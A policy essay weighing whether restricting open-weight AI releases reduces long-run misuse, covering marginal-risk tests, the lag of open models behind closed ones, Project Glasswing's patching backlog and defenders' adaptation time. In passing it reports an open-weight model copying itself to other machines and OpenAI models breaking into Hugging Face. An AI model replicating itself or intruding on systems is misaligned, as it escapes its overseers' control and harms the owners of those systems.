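Biology may also lack the forces that bring other kinds of misuse back down. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, the company's head, Dario Amodei, responded to an open letter in which technology companies had argued that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He said the opposite was at least as likely. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.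 His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

A software company can write and send out a patch in days. A vaccine takes much longer because it has to be tested in trials, manufactured, and injected into each person. Meanwhile, an unchecked outbreak with an R0 of 3 and a ten-day infection grows from 100 infected people to 10 million in about eight weeks.

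Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, and their reason for expecting defenders to win in software is weaker for pathogens. A program has a limited number of flaws, and fixing one removes it. But a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next, and nobody can vaccinate the world against every virus that someone might build. Some defences, such as clean indoor air, good masks and early detection, work against many viruses at once, and governments can put them in place before an attack.

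Amodei presents this as an unproven worry that testing should settle. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it and that the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. That is reassuring about people who use those agents, but Amodei is worried about a contagious virus, for which one successful attack could be enough.

### Which kinds of misuse are endemic

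It makes sense to call a kind of misuse endemic if it happens often enough to be counted and something pushes it back towards its usual level. Spam, mass fraud, extortion for money and botnets meet both conditions. Firms and platforms spend more on defence when these increase, and let some of that effort lapse when they decrease. Their level will change with each generation of models, so an estimate needs a range and regular revision, as health officials already provide for influenza.

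Fake sexual images are common enough to be counted, but little limits their spread. This misuse is constantly present, as the textbook definition of "endemic" requires, but it hasn't reached a steady level yet. An estimate of its long-run harm based on this year's figure would probably be too low.

How often governments attack power grids or hospitals depends on wars and threats of retaliation. Even a long record of attacks in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a conflict.

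An engineered pandemic would be a single event rather than endemic misuse, even if the virus became endemic. Analysts should estimate its expected harm separately from the yearly cost of fraud, by multiplying its probability by the loss it would cause, and state the uncertainty in both. A combined figure would not accurately describe either the pandemic risk or the fraud.

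## Whether restricting a release changes the long-run outcome

Fraud, extortion and botnets may each settle at a costly level, but that cost counts against releasing a model only if restricting the release would change the level or when society reaches it. This is the fourth premise of the argument for counting long-run misuse. The usual objection is that restriction would change neither, because someone else will publish an equally capable model.

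### The inevitability objection

Suppose an American company is deciding whether to publish a model that would add $10 billion a year to the cost of misuse, and a foreign rival will publish an equally capable one on the same day regardless. The added cost may recur for decades, but it will be the same whether or not the American company publishes.

The objection still applies if the rival needs another year. Developers publish many of their methods, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time. If a dozen companies can eventually publish an equal model, one company's restraint only delays the release of a model that capable. The company that holds back also loses users to its rivals, and outside researchers lose access to its model.

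This reasoning is correct when its assumptions hold, but it applies to benefits as well as harms. If a rival will release an equal model anyway, that model will make the same safety research and crop diagnoses possible. A company therefore cannot credit its own release with those benefits while treating the harms as inevitable. Its release affects only what happens before the rival's model arrives and outcomes that depend on whose model people use, such as market share.

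For the objection to bring the cost to zero, it must also be certain that somebody else will publish an equal model. If there is a 90% chance that somebody will and a 10% chance that nobody ever will, restriction prevents an expected cost of $1 billion a year.

The rival's decision may also depend on what other companies do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, it should publish later if its competitors do. Developers can also build on weights that are already public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of further training. Another company with enough computing power could have started from the same published weights. One release can therefore speed up the later releases that seem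 to make it irrelevant.

### Marginal risk

Most policy analysts deal with the objection by asking about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
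2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

To estimate how much an open model adds to the risk of phishing, an analyst would compare emails written with the model to those criminals can already write, and check whether existing filters stop both. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

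The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach after reading 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommends that the government track how long open models take to match the capabilities of the leading closed models. NTIA conceded that evidence of a dangerous capability might appear only after a developer had built or released a model with it. If that first model is closed, officials can still act before open models catch up.

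Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed its risk using both an absolute limit and a marginal comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the model themselves, as they expected attackers to do, to make it as capable as they could at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might add slightly to biological capability but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

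Analysts measure a model's marginal risk against the models and tools that exist today. The counterfactual, which is what would happen if the release were restricted, also includes models and tools that come later. Even if a model is far more dangerous than anything available, restricting it gains only a week if a rival will publish an equally dangerous one next week.

Comparing an open model with a closed one that already gives attackers the same help can also understate the open model's marginal risk, because the closed model may not stay available. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department restricted them. An open model's effect on misuse may therefore last much longer than the closed model's.

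### Ten small steps

Suppose officials allow any release that adds less than $5 billion a year to the cost of misuse. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds $2 billion. Every release passes, because the officials compare it with the models already available, including the earlier releases. After the tenth, misuse costs $20 billion a year more than at the start, which is four times the limit for a single release.

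The releases may still be worthwhile despite their total cost. If each one brings benefits worth $3 billion a year, the ten together leave society $10 billion a year better off. But the officials would also have approved them if the benefits had been worth only $1 billion each, for a net loss of $10 billion a year, because they mistakenly treat every cost below $5 billion as zero. Comparing each release's cost with its benefits would give the right answer in both cases, without adding up costs across releases.

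Releases need to be assessed together when their effects combine. In the economic model of crime, random attacks on a population in which 75% of targets have defences are profitable only if the attack return ratio R is above 4. Suppose R starts at 2 and each release cuts the cost of an attempt by 10%. After six releases R is 3.8, and attacks still lose money. The seventh raises R to 4.2, so attacks become profitable. Under a test of marginal harm, the first six releases would count as harmless and the seventh as the cause of all the attacks, although each release cut the cost by the same percentage.

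Officials could compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, or set a limit on the total harm from all releases. Either method would show how harm adds up across releases. But the developer that reaches the limit might have to withhold a model that adds no more harm than earlier models did. A running total is therefore better for judging whether a release policy is working than for judging a single model.

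### One developer, one government or a coalition

The example of the ten releases assumes that nobody else would have published an equal model. If every developer has a rival about to publish one, no single release adds to misuse costs, but the releases together still add $20 billion a year. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how many of the releases the decision-maker controls.

Suppose five companies will be able to publish equally capable models: American company A in January, Chinese company B in March, American company C in May, Chinese company D in September, and French company E the following January. Three years after company A's date, training becomes so cheap that small groups beyond any government's reach can publish such a model too.

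| Who restricts | First open release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | March, by B | 2 months |
| US government | March, by B | 2 months |
| Chinese government | January, by A | None |
| US and Chinese governments | The following January, by E | 12 months |
| US, Chinese and French governments | After three years, by a small group | 36 months |

Acting alone, the US government achieves no more than company A could, and the Chinese government achieves nothing. Each government could correctly conclude that doing so is almost pointless, but together they would delay the release by a year. So if a restriction fails in one country, that is poor evidence about what an agreement could do.

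In this example, even the largest coalition only delays the model. A standing rule that delayed every new open model by a year might also keep misuse lower for as long as the rule lasted, because attackers who depend on open models would stay a year further behind defenders with access to closed ones. Restricting a single model cannot have that effect if an equally capable one follows.

### How far open models trail closed ones

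Several groups have measured the lag that NTIA wanted to track. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability and found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), that leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. On a longer test, an attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI gives that result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

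The research organisation Epoch AI put open-weight models' lag in hacking at six to seven months in October, according to its *Open-weight models*. On its index of general capability, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The gap in general capability was therefore already short and has not clearly narrowed.

Tests whose questions are public may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on these tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects Moonshot of doing this with Kimi K3, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

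The effect of restricting an open model depends on how soon another open model of equal ability appears. None of these lags measures that directly, and it may take much less time. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. Kimi K3 did better on the hacking tests that both models took, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. If Zhipu had kept GLM-5.2 closed, attackers would have had to wait about six weeks for something better.

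This supports the inevitability objection when only one of several close competitors restricts a release. It is weaker evidence about restriction by governments, because these companies were free to publish. If several major developers had to keep their weights private in the same year, the lag could be much longer.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. In one test, they gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

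The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the final stage of an attack, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

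GLM-5.2 is a better comparison for a marginal-risk test of K3 than the US models are, because its weights were already public. K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2. K3 would easily pass a test against the US models, but UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

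In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and reported that the model's hacking ability had grown during the additional training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without filtering. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws, the filtered model succeeded 81.0% of the time and the unfiltered one 90.5%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still did better than K3.

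This measures a counterfactual unusually directly, because Moonshot could have published the unfiltered version. It also shows that a developer has options between full release and no release. The difference may not last, since users can retrain the published model on the material that was filtered out.

Moonshot justified the release by noting that K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule prevents an open model from setting a new record for hacking capability, but it doesn't limit how capable open models can eventually become. As closed models improve, developers can keep releasing more capable open ones three months later. The rule also treats closed and open models as equivalent, although only closed models stay under their developers' control.

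Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while open models had become better at hacking. The risk from open models can therefore rise even if they stay equally far behind closed ones.

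K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level in AISI's tests. The results came out more than a month after the model's weights were released. As far as those tests show, withholding the weights would have kept this level of ability out of open models for at least a month, and perhaps much longer. The inevitability objection is weaker for a developer in the lead than for one whose rivals have already caught up.

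### The July 2026 dispute in Washington

K3's debut in July set off a dispute about whether the United States should restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

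The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. These arguments are about the value of openness, so they would count against a restriction even if it kept the models from attackers.

Amodei answered three days later, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing to prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a sound objection to that particular ban, because it would remove much of the benefit of open-weight models and leave the harm almost unchanged.

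He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation. The chip controls and the action against distillation could slow the development of Chinese models, and so delay their release even if Chinese companies remained free to publish them. Those two measures would also help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Axios reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. The letter's signatories had commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that many open models run on.

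The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had made the inevitability argument before the letter appeared. Its main evidence concerns Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. This shows that restricting one model may not stop people from getting the same capabilities elsewhere. But Mythos Preview had already found flaws in that software, and knowing that flaws exist makes them easier to find. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack, and K3 completed none of the 41 attacks in the Chrome test.

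R Street Institute also argues that restrictions send users to Chinese models. GLM-5.2, a free alternative that the US government could not switch off, came out the day after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is a good objection to the United States acting alone, but it would be weaker if China also restricted its models, which R Street acknowledges may happen.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the administration's voluntary review, which apparently covers only closed models, should also cover open ones. He wants a ban on any model that fails. He rejects the objection that nobody could enforce a ban, because people usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies.

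His reply works best for very large models, which few people can run at home, and less well for small models or users abroad. The French company Mistral AI once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it, and Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips. A ban would therefore make misuse harder but not impossible, and nobody has measured how much harder.

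Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Clark reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that the tests could become legally required once they had proved reliable. Testing changes the long-run level of misuse only if developers act on the results. In the voluntary stage, a developer could still release a model that did badly on the tests, whereas MacCarthy's ban would impose a consequence. Either system would also need a rule for choosing which existing models to use for comparison, or a long series of small increases could pass.

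### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies published the most capable open-weight models of 2026, so Beijing has more direct control over them than Washington does. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions or bans on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. The draft names no models, but K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. The proposal would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software.

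The draft is fairly lenient towards open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already released as open source, and that new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services. A company might therefore need permission to publish a very large model but not to sell access to it. If officials always grant the licence, the rule will hardly change what attackers can get.

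The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish before the rules take effect. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after the draft appeared and before the public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not adopted final rules by early December, although exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the draft came out. If the final rules keep the exemption, it should cover K3.1 Pro.

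The size limit is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself to other machines in a third of attempts, has 27 billion parameters, and the limit is about 74 times that. The provision on world-leading capabilities might cover an exceptional small model, but it would miss less capable ones that are still useful to criminals.

Even if China strictly restricted open releases, attackers might still get comparable models from American companies. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. American companies could therefore replace a missing Chinese release almost immediately by publishing a model they already have. Whether they would depends on commercial and political considerations. Chinese restrictions might make publishing more attractive,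 because the company with the best open model would face less competition.

A lasting effect therefore probably requires both governments. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China may cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them. MacCarthy expects cooperation to last where the shared interest is clear, narrow and technical. He adds that Washington would have more leverage if it required every model entering the American market to meet its safety rules.

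The Chinese draft gives them some support, since the commerce ministry cites the danger of AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. But the two countries' restrictions are also part of their rivalry, and either might relax its rules to gain users abroad. Reporting incidents to each other is much easier than agreeing which weights their companies may publish. In the five-company example, the delay grows from two months to twelve only if the countries agree on which weights may be published.

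## What a delay is worth to defenders

A restriction by one company may delay an open release by only a few weeks, and even a broad coalition might delay it by no more than a few years. Postponing attacks has some value in itself, but a delay is worth much more if defenders use the time to make those attacks less damaging.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Each year's best model costs more to train than the last, but once one developer has reached a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model whose training compute cost at least an estimated $4.6 million.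 Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a dangerous model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. A government can keep track of the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model, but not of everyone who can spend $10,000. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land has enough in the soil. Each year, inspectors would have to watch more people and would still miss more of the weapons.

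Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed a nonproliferation strategy for AI in 2025. They want to track where advanced chips go, secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into models to keep them from helping attackers. Toner thinks each measure may be useful, but rejects the goal of keeping a dangerous ability from malicious people indefinitely. Although export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, they can limit how many companies build the huge computing clusters that frontier models need, so they may be a good way to gain time.

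She favours limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting so that defenders can start earlier. She thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had judged that its own models were close to giving meaningful help.

The benefit of a longer buffer depends on how long the defence takes. If a defence takes L months from the first warning and the buffer lasts B months, people are exposed for L − B months, or not at all if B is at least L. For example, if the defence takes twelve months and the buffer lasts seven, people are exposed for five months. An eighth month of buffer would cut that to four, so a buffer can be useful even if it ends before the defence is ready. Extra delay adds no protection once the defence is finished, and it only postpones the harm if nobody has started work on the defence.

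Bernardi and colleagues group protective measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack:

- Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute hackers.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by finding and patching flaws in a power company's software.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example with backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

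All of these measures work whichever model the attacker used, but some take much longer than others. A hospital can test its generator in an afternoon, while an international agreement may take years.

### Could restriction leave defences weaker?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. One technical advance that made training cheaper could break that barrier, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on it and neglected other defences. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time, so their position is close to Toner's.

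A related view is that early exposure to weaker models builds defences while attacks are still mild. Some of the history in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay supports this. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with better browsers, better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools that are free to download have outperformed humans at finding flaws for years, and they mainly helped defenders, who had deeper access to their own systems. But for a time during the transition, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

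Both arguments can be tested by comparing a world with the restriction to one without it, starting on the day the restriction fails. From then on, attackers have the same models in both worlds. Misuse does more harm in the restricted world after that day only if defences there are weaker because defenders prepared less. Even then, the restriction may have been worthwhile because it prevented attacks before it failed.

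Suppose 1,000 hospitals share a weakness, and a developer publishes a model that can exploit it. Attackers hit 100 hospitals in the first year, and the alarm leads 700 of the 1,000 to fix the weakness. Attackers then get better tools and eventually hit a fifth of the remaining 300, which brings the total to 160. Now suppose a restriction instead prevents all these attacks for a year and then fails, and attackers hit a fifth of the hospitals that are still vulnerable. The restriction leads to fewer attacks if more than 200 hospitals fix the weakness during that year. If early attacks do half as much damage as later ones, more than 450 have to fix it for the restriction to reduce the total damage. Milder early attacks therefore weaken the case for restriction, but it can still reduce the damage even if far fewer than 700 hospitals fix the weakness during the delay.

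Delaying exposure to a disease can also help or harm. In Greece, partial vaccination postponed rubella to an age at which it did more harm, while people who avoided COVID-19 until they had been vaccinated were much less likely to die of it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares a wasted AI buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus largely under control for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few vulnerable old people took them. When the policy ended, a large wave of deaths followed.

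The early-exposure argument is weaker for hacking than for disease, because a hacked hospital gains no immunity unless its staff fix the flaw.

Kapoor and Narayanan give a political reason why governments that restrict models might prepare less. A president acting alone can restrict models and put most of the burden on AI companies. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, so a government may restrict models and neglect resilience. Restriction can also keep useful models from defenders.

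### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders and kept it from the public. The project began with about 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined in June, from over 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need similar tools.

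Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, and that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. By the end of July, the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

It is harder to tell how many they fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Outsiders can only follow the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table compares Anthropic's May count, which Coopersmith passed on to a security mailing list (2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), with its November count (Anthropic, 2026).

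| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The actual time would probably be shorter, because some patches go uncounted and some reports are duplicates, mistakes or too minor to fix. Still, this period was meant for fixing flaws, and the number waiting for a patch tripled.

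The main shortage was of people to check reports and write patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses using a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to report the flaws to a volunteer and wait.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that this figure covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of patching. VulnCheck's criticism of the reports themselves is more persuasive. In a batch of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess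 nine. Sorting out mistaken reports takes time that maintainers could spend on patches.

Publishing the model's weights in April would have let many more people, including attackers, look for flaws. It would have helped companies that had no early access and could fix their own code. But most open-source projects already had more reports than they could handle, so further reports would mainly have added to the backlog.

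### From a patch to a protected machine

By late May, maintainers had taken two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. They had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so if the average covers only finished patches, the true delay is longer. Users then have to install the patch, which Cisco Talos found typically takes companies 30 to 90 days. Together, these figures suggest six to fifteen weeks from report to protection at a company that keeps its software up to date. There can also be a delay before a flaw is reported. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers.

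People who find a software flaw usually publish its details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, plans to publish after 90 days even without a patch and to cut the limit to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). Deadlines push developers to work faster, but publishing the details also saves attackers from having to find the flaw themselves. Early access to Mythos can therefore protect organisations that update quickly but leave those that never update more exposed.

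Many of the machines that rarely get updates are devices other than ordinary computers. An industry expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* lists old security cameras, door-access panels, and heating and ventilation controls, which owners often don't keep track of and seldom patch.

Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are also slow to patch. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that they run old systems they cannot easily interrupt and compete for security staff with richer employers such as banks. They could get by while skilled attackers were scarce, but AI makes them easier to attack too. A hospital cannot adopt a new model immediately, because its staff have to supervise it and make sure it doesn't disrupt care. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme to choose the most important defenders, adapt AI tools to their systems and send engineers to install them. An American health research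 agency is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching tools for hospitals.

### How long the Mythos buffer lasted

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, less than ten weeks after Glasswing began. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. On AISI's tests it was months behind in hacking too, although SecureWorld reported in a headline that it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* advises companies not to treat it as a replacement for Mythos.

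Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading American models, but trailed two of them on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners controlled access in the meantime. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to write a patch for one serious flaw, so a delay of that length leaves no time for anyone to install it.

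The buffer lasted about seven months if it ended in early November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. On AISI's tests, that model matched Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models in this class within six to twelve months, and the first open-weight one came out five months later.

The buffer was never complete. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users and close accounts. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without any new release.

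### The attacks so far

By 9 November VulnCheck had counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have exploited two of them, one in Ghost, a program for running websites, and one in a file server called Rejetto. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the most important flaws in time. And because the count includes only flaws credited to Anthropic, it would miss attacks through flaws that criminals found on their own.

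It is also too early to judge, because according to AISI's tests, attackers have had an open-weight model of this strength for only about a month. But weaker systems can already do harm. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The clearest case of restrictions hindering a defender came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Such refusals are common by design. In one test of 50 hacking tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on all 50 for ordinary customers, on 46 for customers approved for defensive work, and on none for customers with "red team" access. A company under attack may not have time to apply for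 approval.

This is a good argument for giving more defenders access before an emergency, and for having some capable open-weight models available. GLM-5.2 was enough here, so the case doesn't show that defenders need open-weight models as capable as Mythos. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's point applies best to companies like his, with staff who can run a large model during an emergency.

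The Glasswing partners looked for flaws much harder than before, so restriction clearly did not reduce their preparation. There is no good measure of how it affected preparation at hospitals and small utilities without early access. Most of them would have been just as short of staff if Anthropic had published the weights.

### Biological defences take longer

Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls. Experts could run such a trial within a few months, but closing the gaps might take much longer.

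Vaccines are the slowest of these. Britain began vaccinating against COVID-19 eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which was exceptionally fast. A buffer as long as the one for Mythos, starting when the genome was published, would have ended four months before the first injection. Developers couldn't start on a vaccine for a specific engineered virus during the buffer, because they wouldn't know which virus to expect. They could work on vaccines for whole families of viruses and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, but both take years.

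A government can build stockpiles steadily during a delay. It can buy masks within months if factories have spare capacity, and masks work against any airborne virus. If it buys enough for 100,000 hospital workers each month, a seven-month delay gives it time to protect 700,000 before the danger arrives. The masks it has already bought are useful even if the delay ends before the stockpile is complete.

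Screening DNA orders falls in between. A company that already checks its orders can quickly update its list of dangerous sequences. Making every seller in the world check would require laws in many countries, and a determined attacker may need only one seller who doesn't. A delay of months is enough to improve existing screening, but probably not to get every seller to screen.

### What defenders can finish in seven months

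The table shows how much a buffer as long as the one for Mythos could help each of the main defences. The patching entries draw on the times above, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Defence | Type | Can defenders finish it in seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software that updates itself | Defence | Mostly, if its developer has enough staff |
| Patching a well-run company's systems | Defence | Yes, for flaws that already have patches |
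| Making backups and practising recovery | Remedy | Yes, in most organisations |
| Clearing the open-source backlog | Defence | Only the most serious flaws |
| Modernising hospitals and utilities | Defence | No |
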